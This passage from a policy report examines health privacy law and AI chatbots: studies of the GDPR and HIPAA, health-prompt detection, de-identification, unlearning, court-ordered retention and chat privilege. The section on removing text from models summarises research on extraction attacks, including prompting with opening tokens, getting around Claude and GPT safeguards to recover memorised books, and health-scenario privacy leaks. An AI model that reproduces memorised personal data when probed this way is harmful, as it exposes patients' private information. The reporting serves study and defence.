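This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to keep less data. But the study measured the volume of data, so it cannot show whether firms deleted medical details or old product photographs. It also covered only one cloud company's customers.

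Privacy laws can also reduce choice. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the apps to the GDPR, and found that half as many new apps arrived. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run. The GDPR affected the whole store at once, so the researchers had no unaffected apps for comparison. They also did not put a value on the privacy that users gained. Many of the apps that left had few users. Users might be no worse off without a health chatbot that has no privacy policy, like six of those that Yener and colleagues tested.

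Large companies may cope better with data-protection law than small ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the GDPR took effect. The vendor market became 17% more concentrated, to Google's advantage. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many vendors as before, so at least the drop in vendor use was brief.

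Laws that require companies to report breaches seem to help a little. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used FTC complaints from 2002 to 2009, a period when US states adopted such laws at different times, to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Many victims never complain to the FTC, so the figure is rough. The benefit also depends on what the thief took. Someone who learns that their Social Security number has leaked can freeze their credit, but a patient can do very little about a leaked diagnosis. The Senate HELP Committee's *Strengthening Health Data Privacy for Americans* notes that a person cannot change a cancer diagnosis after it is disclosed.

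Health privacy laws have had mixed effects on the spread of technology. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) compared hospitals in states with and without laws restricting the release of patient information. The laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24%, apparently because the records were less useful when hospitals could not easily exchange them. *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) examined networks for exchanging health records. Among states that subsidised these networks, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in the number of working networks. Privacy rules may therefore help a technology spread if patients' distrust was holding it back.

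HIPAA itself is harder to study because it took effect nationwide, leaving no states without it for comparison. Researchers have instead looked at particular security measures. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption. Losses through staff fraud and missing equipment rose, perhaps because staff relied on the encryption and took less care. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that health organisations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures later. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. Both studies found associations, which other differences between the organisations could partly explain.

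Fixing security after a breach may also harm patients. *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) compared hospitals that had been breached with hospitals that had not. In the three years after a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that new login procedures slowed staff down, though they could not observe this directly. Similar checks at a chatbot company would put far fewer lives at risk.

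### How far the results apply to AI providers

The GDPR studies mostly cover small companies, but most people's chats are with a few very large ones. OpenAI or Google would not leave a market because of compliance costs that drove out the maker of a free flashlight app, but the makers of small health apps built on their models might. A strict law could then move more blood-test reports into the largest companies' databases, where a single breach does the most damage.

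Enforcement would also be easier with few companies to watch. The Office for Civil Rights spends much of its time on very numerous organisations, such as ambulance services and small medical practices. The same number of staff could examine six AI developers far more closely, if they had the technical skill.

Hospital records are largely arranged in fields, such as birth date and test result. Even so, hospitals told the Senate HELP Committee that they had trouble separating the parts of an electronic record they should share from those they should withhold. Some shared too little for fear of sharing too much. Chats have no fields, so health information in them would be harder to separate. A chatbot company that feared penalties might therefore refuse to discuss health, and users would lose something they value.

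The finding that firms stored less data under the GDPR probably applies to AI providers less well than the other findings do. Many firms keep old data only because storage is cheap, and a modest rise in cost is enough to make them delete it. AI providers have better reasons to keep chats, since users want their history and the companies want training data, so a 20% rise in the cost of data might not make them keep less. OpenAI's temporary chats show that the companies could keep less than they do, but a law would probably have to limit retention directly.

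### Deterrence, or repair after a breach

Supporters of HIPAA enforcement can fairly say that its successes are hard to see, because no one counts the breaches that a better password system prevented. The office secured changes in 1,333 cases in 2024, and its settlements usually include a plan that it monitors for one to three years. It argues that announcing a settlement reminds other organisations of their duties. Covered entities told the Senate committee that they could largely comply with HIPAA, which suggests that many follow its rules as part of their ordinary work.

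The evidence from investigations is less favourable to enforcement. The HHS Office for Civil Rights reports that organisations often introduced multi-factor authentication only after an attacker had got in. Penalties also usually come after a breach, as in four settlements over ransomware attacks in April 2026. Lopez reports in *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities* that these settlements totalled $1,165,000 for breaches that affected 427,000 people, which is less than three dollars a person. The FTC's health-data cases and the European fines on AI providers likewise came after the companies had shared or mishandled the data.

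Deterrence is most plausible where someone outside the company is likely to notice a violation. A company that sells blood-test results to advertisers may leave traces that researchers, journalists or a former employee can find, and a patient who is refused a record can report the refusal. Keeping a blood-test report for too long or training a model on it leaves no such trace. HIPAA also sets no maximum storage period, so even a well-funded Office for Civil Rights would have no grounds to penalise an AI provider simply for keeping the report.

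## Practical obstacles: recognising, deleting and withholding sensitive text

Even if Congress required AI providers to protect health information and gave a regulator enough staff to check compliance, providers would still have to recognise that information in users' prompts, delete it when a patient asked, and keep it from outsiders. Recognising it is harder for an AI provider than for a hospital, which knows that its records are medical, because blood-test reports reach the provider in the same stream as recipes and computer code.

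### Finding the health prompts

A data-based law such as Washington's My Health My Data Act covers a prompt only if it contains certain kinds of information, so a provider needs a way to identify those prompts. There are too many for people to review, so it would have to use an automatic detector. Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many prompts when most of them don't contain the information it is looking for.

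In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 50,000 concern health. Its detector catches 95% of the health prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| Prompts (invented figures) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About health | 47,500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| About something else | 19,000 | 931,000 | 950,000 |
| All | 66,500 | 933,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 71% of the detector's flags are right, and the share falls quickly for rarer subjects. If only 10,000 of the prompts concerned health, the detector would flag 9,500 of them but also wrongly flag 19,800 others, so only 32% of its flags would be right. This problem would arise sooner under a law confined to one kind of health data, such as reproductive health, than under a broad one.

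How much the mistakes matter depends on what a flag does. If it only keeps a prompt out of training, the provider loses 2% of its other training data to the 19,000 false alarms, and it could tolerate the extra false alarms from a much more sensitive detector. If a flag brings up a consent form, users see a form about health data on 19,000 requests about something else. In both cases, the 2,500 missed prompts get no protection, and the people who wrote them have no way of knowing.

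The 95% figure also depends on a shared definition of a health prompt, and state laws differ on what counts. Detectors tend to do worse on text unlike their training examples. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one collection of medical notes and found only 39% of the names in another, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. Finding names is a different task from finding health topics, but the result suggests that a provider shouldn't assume a detector it buys will work on chats. To check, the provider would need people to read some of those chats.

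Leaving the judgement to the chatbot would be unwise. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports privacy leaks in 86% of adversarial health scenarios across 15 models.

Checking every conversation for sensitive text, as such a law would require, adds little intrusion, because the model already processes every word and providers already scan for abuse. Privacy advocates can still object to the inspection, but they have a stronger case against keeping the results. A list of accounts that have discussed HIV would be more useful to a thief than the unsorted chats, and the list would itself be health data under Washington's definition. A provider could reduce this risk by acting on each flag and then deleting it.

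A law could instead protect every prompt equally, roughly as the GDPR does outside its special rules for sensitive data. The provider would then not need to detect sensitive text, but it would have to treat a request for a pasta recipe as carefully as a diagnosis. If the law required consent before training, the provider would lose most of its ordinary chats as training data to protect the roughly 5% of chats that concern health.

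### Taking the patient out of the text

A provider that cannot reliably identify prompts about health might instead try to remove identifying details from every prompt. HIPAA recognises two ways of de-identifying a record, which HHS explains in its guidance.

Under the "Safe Harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. It would delete the patient's name, insurance number and medical record number from the blood-test report, and reduce the birth date and test date to the year. It could keep the state, the cholesterol result and usually the first three digits of the ZIP code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

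Under the "Expert Determination" method, a person with suitable statistical experience determines that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is "very small", and documents why. This method can preserve details that a researcher needs, such as exact dates. HIPAA sets no number for "very small", and HHS acknowledges that the risk after either de-identification method is "not zero". Even so, HIPAA stops restricting the data once it is de-identified, and the hospital doesn't need a contract that forbids the recipient to re-identify patients.

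The rules are the same for free text but harder to apply. Two of HHS's examples involve the kind of detail that is common in chats. In one, a note mentions that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, which the hospital must remove. In the other, a note contains only the words "Newark, NJ", which may stay because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home.

Software for removing identifying details from medical text has improved, but its published scores can overstate how much it removes. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a tool for Greek medical notes, discusses an earlier test in which a model running on local hardware removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German letters. That test counted only names, birth dates, patient numbers and addresses. In the Greek evaluation, 254 of the 271 identifiers that the tool missed were dates of care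 or details of institutions, which the German test did not count. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that the human-made answer keys used for scoring also miss some identifiers, so a tool can leave those in and still get a perfect score.

Removing too much text also does harm. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) cites a review by physicians in which most of the wrong deletions changed a note's clinical meaning. For example, a tool that mistook "Parkinson" for a surname would delete the diagnosis.

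Even after every identifier is removed, the remaining text can help identify the patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured this risk using 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of New York University's hospital system. They ran the notes through a standard de-identification tool, then trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. For patients the model had not seen, they searched a patient database for people who matched the guesses and picked one at random.

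The chance of naming the right patient is the chance that the matching group includes the patient, divided by the number of people in the group. In a hypothetical case where the group included the patient 10% of the time and had 30 members, the chance would be 0.1 ÷ 30, or about 0.33%. Jiang and colleagues' best result was 0.34%, about 37 times the result of always guessing the most common answer.

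Jiang and colleagues also tested how well a model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model scored about 59 from the diagnosis alone, 78 from the de-identified note and 83 from the original. Removing the identifiers therefore took away only a small part of the information about where the patient lived. They conclude that the medical content that makes a note useful also helps identify the patient, so better software cannot solve the problem by itself.

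The attack failed more than 99% of the time, even though the researchers assumed an attacker with a complete patient database and labelled notes to train on. Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret* reported that the team had found re-identification "trivial", which these results do not support. Jiang and colleagues extrapolate to more than 800,000 Americans in cities, which is doubtful because each matching group would contain more people in a larger population. However, they used a small, old model and picked at random within each group. An attacker with a current model and web search would probably do better.

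There is little sign that anyone has carried out such attacks on real patients. BIDMC's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022) describes a search of the medical literature and more than 10,000 US media publications from 2016 to 2021, which found no report of anyone re-identifying a patient from publicly available health data. However, people who do this for gain would not announce it, and the search ended before ChatGPT existed. The risk is probably still low for most patients, but it is higher for someone with a rare disease or an unusual life.

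The New York study does not by itself oblige hospitals to change anything. According to HHS, merely knowing about re-identification research does not give a hospital "actual knowledge" that a recipient will use those methods. Chats would be harder to de-identify than hospital notes, because people write about their jobs, streets and relatives, and the provider holds years of these messages under one account with an email address.

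Differential privacy offers a stronger, mathematical guarantee by making random changes to the text. A setting called epsilon controls how much the result can reveal about the original, and lower values give more privacy. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) tested whether notes altered this way could still train a model to spot drug side effects. At the stricter settings, some versions kept fewer than ten of the labelled links between a drug and a disorder, too few to train on.

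Removing identifiers before the prompt leaves the patient's device is more practical, and is one of the measures that Mireshghallah and Li recommend. It suits the blood-test report well, since a chatbot can explain the results using the patient's age and sex, without the name or insurance number. But the software will miss some identifying details, and the provider can still connect the prompt to the patient's account.

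The patient could also run the whole model at home. Lavender Jiang, who led the New York study, told Straight Arrow News that open models on secure local hardware may be good enough for many personal health questions. No provider would then receive the report, so the patient would not need legal protection from one. But the patient would need a fairly powerful computer, would have to keep it secure, and would usually get a weaker model than the best commercial ones.

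### Taking the text out of a model

Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each next word of the training text. The model picks up only general patterns from most text, but it may memorize a passage that is distinctive or appears many times. Someone who supplies the opening words of that passage can sometimes get the model to produce the rest.

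Researchers usually test whether a model has memorised a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) by giving it the first 50 and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two.

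Harry Potter was an extreme case. Most of the study's experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less of the text. Newer models have since replaced the four tested, but the study shows that a company cannot rely on a chatbot's safeguards to stop it from reproducing memorised text.

Model size also affects how much memorised text can be extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured extraction from three versions of Meta's Llama 2. For *The Great Gatsby*, the rate rose from about 1% in the smallest version to 21% in the largest. The usual exact-match test missed some memorised passages because the model reproduced them with a word or two changed. A leaked blood-test report would still expose a patient's results if only its punctuation were wrong.

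Mireshghallah and Li argue that people overrate the danger from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model rarely memorises text that appears fewer than four times. They worry more about fine-tuning, a later stage that often uses customers' chats, because it repeats a smaller set of text more often. The distinction is reasonable, and it means that patients cannot judge how likely a leak is from studies of famous books, which exist online in many copies.

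The most likely attacker may be someone the patient knows, such as an employer or a former spouse, who would have a better chance of success than a stranger. MIT News reports that in tests of models trained on medical records, a model was more likely to leak information about a patient if the attacker already knew a lot about that patient.

European authorities disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data. If the law does require removal, the only certain method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data in question, which is far too expensive to do for each request. A provider can reduce the cost by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the affected one, but this usually lowers quality somewhat.

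Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model so that it is less likely to produce the text. They can stop it from reproducing a known passage, but the provider still cannot show that the information is gone. Researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material by training a model a little further or rewording their questions. Unlearning can also make the model less accurate on related subjects. The provider also needs a copy of the blood-test report to suppress it and check that this worked, even though it is trying to remove that text.

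A filter on the model's answers is easier to build. OpenAI has one to stop its models from reproducing protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Filters catch close copies better than paraphrases, and they don't change the model's weights.

It is much simpler never to train on the report. The provider then has nothing to unlearn, and an inspector can check its training records instead of examining the weights. The drawback is that chats show the provider what patients ask and where the answers fail, and a model that learns from them may give better medical explanations. The provider could ask for volunteers, though they might not be typical of its users. It could also wait a month or two before training on any chat, so that a patient who regretted sharing the report could delete it in time.

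### Court orders to keep deleted chats

A court can order an AI provider to keep chats that the provider has promised to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without paying for them. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence of copying.

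OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order to keep deleted chats covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. If a patient using a covered version deleted a chat about a blood test that June, OpenAI had to keep it, even though the patient had no part in the lawsuit. The company called the demand an overreach and appealed. The newspaper also had a legitimate interest, since deletion could have destroyed evidence for its case.

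The two sides then reached an agreement, and on October 9 Wang ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to keep data it had already preserved, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts, which MLex does not name. OpenAI said that it stored the older data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

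Wang had already ordered the company to keep logs. In March 2026 she also ordered it to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed its filter for books and articles, Bloomberg Law reported. These logs contain the chatbot's answers, which can include a patient's test results.

HIPAA would not have prevented any of this. HHS's *Judicial and Administrative Proceedings* confirms that a hospital may disclose patients' information to comply with a court order, but only what the order authorises. If Congress extended HIPAA to OpenAI, the company could do the same.

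Short retention works better. The 2025 order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. But a patient whose chats disappear cannot compare this year's results with last year's explanation. Someone who followed dangerous advice from a chatbot would also have no log to prove it, unless they had saved a copy.

### Safety monitoring and police requests

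AI providers have reason to keep some prompts so that they can investigate misuse. A person planning an attack might spread the questions over several weeks, and a company that deletes every prompt immediately cannot see the pattern. Most providers therefore keep flagged prompts longer than the rest.

Dangerous prompts are much rarer than medical ones, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 95 dangerous prompts and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the company kept every flagged prompt for two years, as Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed, more than nine in ten of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. The company could delete most of the harmless prompts after a quick human review, but a stranger would have read them.

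Police may also want users' chats. According to HHS, HIPAA lists the situations in which hospitals can give police a patient's records without the patient's permission. Hospitals can comply with a court order, a warrant or a grand jury subpoena. They can also comply with an agency's written demand that no judge has approved, if the information is relevant, the request is specific and de-identified data could not be used instead. To help find a suspect or a missing person, a hospital can disclose a name, birth date, Social Security number and blood type, but not a DNA analysis. It can also warn police about a serious and imminent threat.

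HIPAA therefore puts conditions on police access but does not rule it out. Consumer chatbot companies have no comparable list of conditions. The Stored Communications Act may require a warrant for the contents of chats, if it covers chatbots at all, and otherwise much depends on the company's policy. Extending HIPAA would give users somewhat clearer protection, including the rule, which already applies to hospitals, that disclosures should usually be limited to the minimum necessary.

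Encryption that the provider cannot undo would go further. The user's device can hold the only key to the stored chats, as it does with Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, so the company has nothing readable to hand over. The model still has to process each new prompt in readable form. Apple runs some of its AI on servers designed so that its staff cannot read the data during processing, and the servers do not keep the data after the reply. Users have to trust the design of that hardware. With encrypted storage, users who lose their key may also lose their chat history. The company also loses most of its ability to review abuse, including attempts to harm others.

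### Whether a chat can be privileged

Some conversations have stronger protection than privacy law provides. Attorney–client privilege generally lets a person refuse to reveal confidential talks with a lawyer, even to a court. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that the privilege did not cover conversations with a chatbot (Rakoff, 2026).

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, he used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence, and later shared the results with his lawyers. The prosecution wanted to read the 31 documents that recorded these exchanges.

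Rakoff rejected the claim of privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because under its privacy policy Anthropic collected users' prompts, trained on them and could disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude on his lawyers' instructions, and Claude's responses state that it cannot give formal legal advice. The separate protection for material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit did not apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own.

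The second reason connects privilege to data protection, because a law that barred AI providers from training on prompts or disclosing them freely would give users a better argument that their chats were confidential. Claude would still not be a lawyer, though, so such a law would probably not have changed the result. A patient would face the same difficulty in claiming that a chat about a blood test deserved the protection some courts give to talks with a doctor. Rakoff also held that when Heppner typed into Claude what his lawyers had told him, he waived any privilege in it. A court could apply that reasoning to a therapist's notes that a patient pasted into a chatbot.

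Other judges may disagree. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that a week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court protected material that a litigant had prepared with AI. The rulings may differ because that litigant was preparing her own case without a lawyer. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere.

Some people have proposed a new privilege for AI chats. Without one, the safest course is to let a lawyer direct the work. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as the lawyers' agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* considers this suggestion more notable than the ruling. AI Law Wiki adds that courts may treat business products differently when they come with promises of confidentiality. Both options cost money, and many people ask a chatbot about the law because they cannot afford a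 lawyer.

FBI agents seized the documents from Heppner's home under a search warrant, not from Anthropic, so shorter retention or better encryption at the company would not have kept them from the prosecution.

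## Legal and political obstacles in the United States

HHS cannot extend HIPAA to chatbot companies by rewriting its own regulations, because the 1996 act itself lists the kinds of organisations it covers. Even if HHS classed a chatbot's explanations as health care, the act would not cover OpenAI, because it covers health care providers only if they carry out certain electronic transactions, such as billing insurers, and OpenAI doesn't bill insurers.

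HHS faced the same limit with hospitals' contractors. Its original Privacy Rule of 2000 could reach them only through their contracts with hospitals. HHS could not penalise contractors directly until Congress authorised it to do so in 2009.

### Two attempts to read HIPAA broadly

HHS has more freedom to decide what HIPAA's rules require than whom they cover, but it has lost two important cases in Texas even over the requirements.

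The first case concerned tracking tools on hospital websites. In December 2022 HHS issued a bulletin on when the data these tools collect counts as health information under HIPAA. It counted, for example, a record linking an IP address, which identifies an internet connection, to a visit to a public page about a particular illness. After hospitals sued, HHS revised the bulletin in March 2024 so that such a record counted only if the visitor was viewing the page because of their own health.

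In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2024), Judge Mark Pittman of the federal district court for northern Texas ruled that HHS had exceeded its authority. HIPAA covers information only if it relates to an individual's health, care or payment for care, and identifies that individual or gives a reasonable basis for doing so. Someone who opens a page for booking dialysis appointments may be a patient, a patient's daughter or a researcher, and the hospital can't tell which. HHS called it common sense that some visitors came about their own health. Pittman accepted that most might, but the act's wording is "relates to", and Congress could have written "may relate to" if it had meant that.

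HHS also argued that no one could challenge the bulletin in court because it was only guidance. Pittman disagreed, because HHS had used the bulletin to tell every hospital what it would treat as a violation. He struck down only the part about this combination of data and called much of the rest sound. HHS appealed, then dropped the appeal.

The ruling would not help a chatbot company much if Congress extended HIPAA to it. Pittman wrote that the Privacy Rule would apply if a hospital's page asked visitors why they had come, and users usually give that reason in a medical chat. The ruling would help more with chats that only hint at an illness, such as a request for low-sugar recipes.

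The second case was over a rule on reproductive health records. HHS issued the rule in 2024 in response to the Supreme Court ending the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. It barred hospitals and clinics from disclosing these records to help anyone investigate or punish a person merely for seeking, obtaining or providing care that was lawful where it took place. Unlike the bulletin, the rule was a formal regulation, and HHS had considered about 25,900 public comments on it. Carmen Purl, a doctor who owns a clinic in Texas, sued, arguing that the rule would obstruct the clinic's duty to report child abuse.

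In *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of the same district court struck down most of the rule nationwide, for three reasons:

- HIPAA says that nothing in it may limit state laws on reporting child abuse or investigating threats to public health. The rule did limit them, because a clinic had to judge whether the care had been lawful and whether the request was honest before it could answer.
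- HHS had redefined "person" and "public health" in ways that narrowed this protection for state laws, and Congress had not given it the power to do so.
- Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. HIPAA refers to a single category of identifiable health information, and Kacsmaryk found no clear permission to give records of politically disputed procedures extra protection.

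The major questions doctrine would be the most serious threat to an HHS rule on chatbots. In the federal appeals court that covers Texas, an agency can trigger the doctrine by regulating a significant portion of the American economy, even if the subject is not politically divisive. Judge Kacsmaryk quoted a legal scholar's complaint about agencies that use "vague, old statutes to solve the pressing problems of the day". That complaint would fit HHS if it used HIPAA, a 1996 insurance law, to regulate AI.

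Kacsmaryk's reasoning on this point is open to criticism. HHS has long protected psychotherapists' notes more strictly than other records, under the same words in the act. Kacsmaryk answered that those notes raised no major question. That answer seems to make HHS's power to protect a record depend on how controversial the treatment is. After the change of president, HHS stopped defending the rule's legality, though Kacsmaryk considered its earlier arguments. Republican attorneys general had filed three similar lawsuits, according to Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, which criticised the ruling. HHS did not appeal, so one district judge's decision removed the protection across the country.

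### Less deference to agencies

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's expertise persuasive.

Pittman found HIPAA's definition unambiguous eight days before *Loper Bright*, so HHS would probably have lost that case under the old approach too. *Loper Bright* makes more difference where a statute's wording is unclear, as with the FTC's breach rule for health apps. The FTC finished that rule in April 2024, when it could still expect courts to defer when it treated the maker of a diet or sleep app as a health care provider. If an AI provider challenged that definition today, a judge would have to decide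 independently whether Congress had meant it.

A new statute would avoid most of these problems, because Congress can name AI providers directly and leave details to an agency. Under *Loper Bright*, if Congress expressly gives an agency discretion, judges check that the agency has stayed within its limits and given good reasons. The version of the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA) that a Senate committee approved this summer gives HHS this kind of discretion over AI. It directs HHS to write regulations on how the "minimum necessary" standard applies to information used to train or run a model, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, an analysis by the software company Sahha. Kacsmaryk found no such instruction in HIPAA.

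An instruction from Congress to HHS settles only the question it covers. If Congress told HHS how to regulate training but left it unclear whether a general chatbot counts as a health service, companies would take that question to court, where HHS's opinion would carry limited weight.

### Whether limits on data restrict speech

Even a clear statute has to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. The main precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011), which concerned pharmacy records showing which doctors prescribe which drugs. Companies such as IMS Health bought this information without patients' names and sold reports on it to drug makers, whose sales representatives used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. The Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* explains that representatives can target their visits better when they know more about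 a doctor. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the information for marketing, and drug makers from using it for marketing, unless the doctor agreed.

The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", as quoted in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia. Vermont had restricted one kind of speaker with one kind of message. Researchers could use the same records, as could the state when encouraging doctors to prescribe cheaper drugs. The three dissenters saw the law as ordinary regulation of business.

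Szoka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, interpreted the decision to mean that government must trust the marketplace of ideas "unless fraud or deception occurs". On this view, an AI provider may use what it learns from a blood-test report it lawfully receives, and a law requiring consent before training restricts the creation of information.

Kennedy's opinion is more limited than that. He wrote that Vermont might instead have allowed disclosure in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as HIPAA does, and that such a law would present "quite a different case". The records also identified doctors, who had much less at stake than a patient whose own test results are for sale.

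Defenders of privacy laws reply that the law has long imposed duties of confidentiality on people who receive secrets. Doctors and lawyers cannot publish what patients and clients tell them, and courts do not treat this as censorship. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a newspaper from a lawsuit for breaking a promise to keep a source's name secret. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld an FTC order that stopped the credit bureau TransUnion from selling marketing lists based on people's credit files. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that companies people must trust with their data are "information fiduciaries", with duties like a doctor's.

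This reply fits the blood-test report well, since the patient shares the report to get help. An AI provider could object that it never agreed to keep what users type confidential. In *Heppner*, the case about a defendant's chats with Claude, the judge relied on privacy terms that let Anthropic train on prompts and disclose them. But a doctor cannot escape the duty of confidentiality by disclaiming it on a form, and a legislature could apply the same principle to AI providers.

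Courts have been more willing to uphold limits on sharing customers' data than on a company's own use of it. In 1999 a federal appeals court in Denver threw out a rule requiring phone companies to get customers' explicit consent before using their calling records for certain marketing, ruling that regulators had not shown why an opt-out would be inadequate. In 2009 the appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a requirement for explicit consent before phone companies shared such records with outside marketing partners.

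These precedents suggest roughly the following risks for laws on AI providers.

| Rule | Provider's best argument | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| No sale of health data to advertisers, but sale to others allowed | The law singles out one purpose, as Vermont's did | Highest |
| No sale or sharing without consent, with few exceptions | Selling information is speech | Fairly low, because it resembles HIPAA |
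| Consent before training | Learning from text is part of creating new speech | Uncertain, with few precedents |
| A maximum storage period | The provider needs old chats to write better answers | Low |
| Security measures and breach notices | The law compels the provider to make a statement | Very low |

A requirement that providers get consent before training on what users type is hard to classify under confidentiality law. That law usually concerns disclosure, and a provider that trains on a user's text doesn't show it to anyone. But some duties also forbid using a secret for one's own profit, as with trade secrets. A consent requirement would be easier to defend than a limit on the chatbot's answers, because it would only remove some training text and the chatbot could still discuss any subject.

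Exemptions can help a bill win votes, but they can also make the law harder to defend in court. An exemption for small firms or researchers may be sensible, but each one helps a company argue that the law favours some speakers over others.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

For now, the stricter protections come from the states, and some members of Congress want to override part of them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans circulated similar language that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

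On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so it also directed officials to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was to leave some kinds of state law alone, including laws on child safety, but the order did not name health privacy as an exception.

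Washington's My Health My Data Act is probably not an "AI law" in the order's sense, since it applies equally to a chatbot and a pharmacy's website. To defeat it in court, the Justice Department would need an independent legal argument, such as that the act burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Washington act is most vulnerable where it covers people elsewhere whose data only passes through the state. Connecticut's requirement that companies disclose whether they train language models on personal data is more vulnerable to challenge, because it is about AI and the order told officials to look for disclosure requirements that might violate the First Amendment.

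Congress could do much more than the order, and members of both parties worked on bills in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The override covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models", and the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

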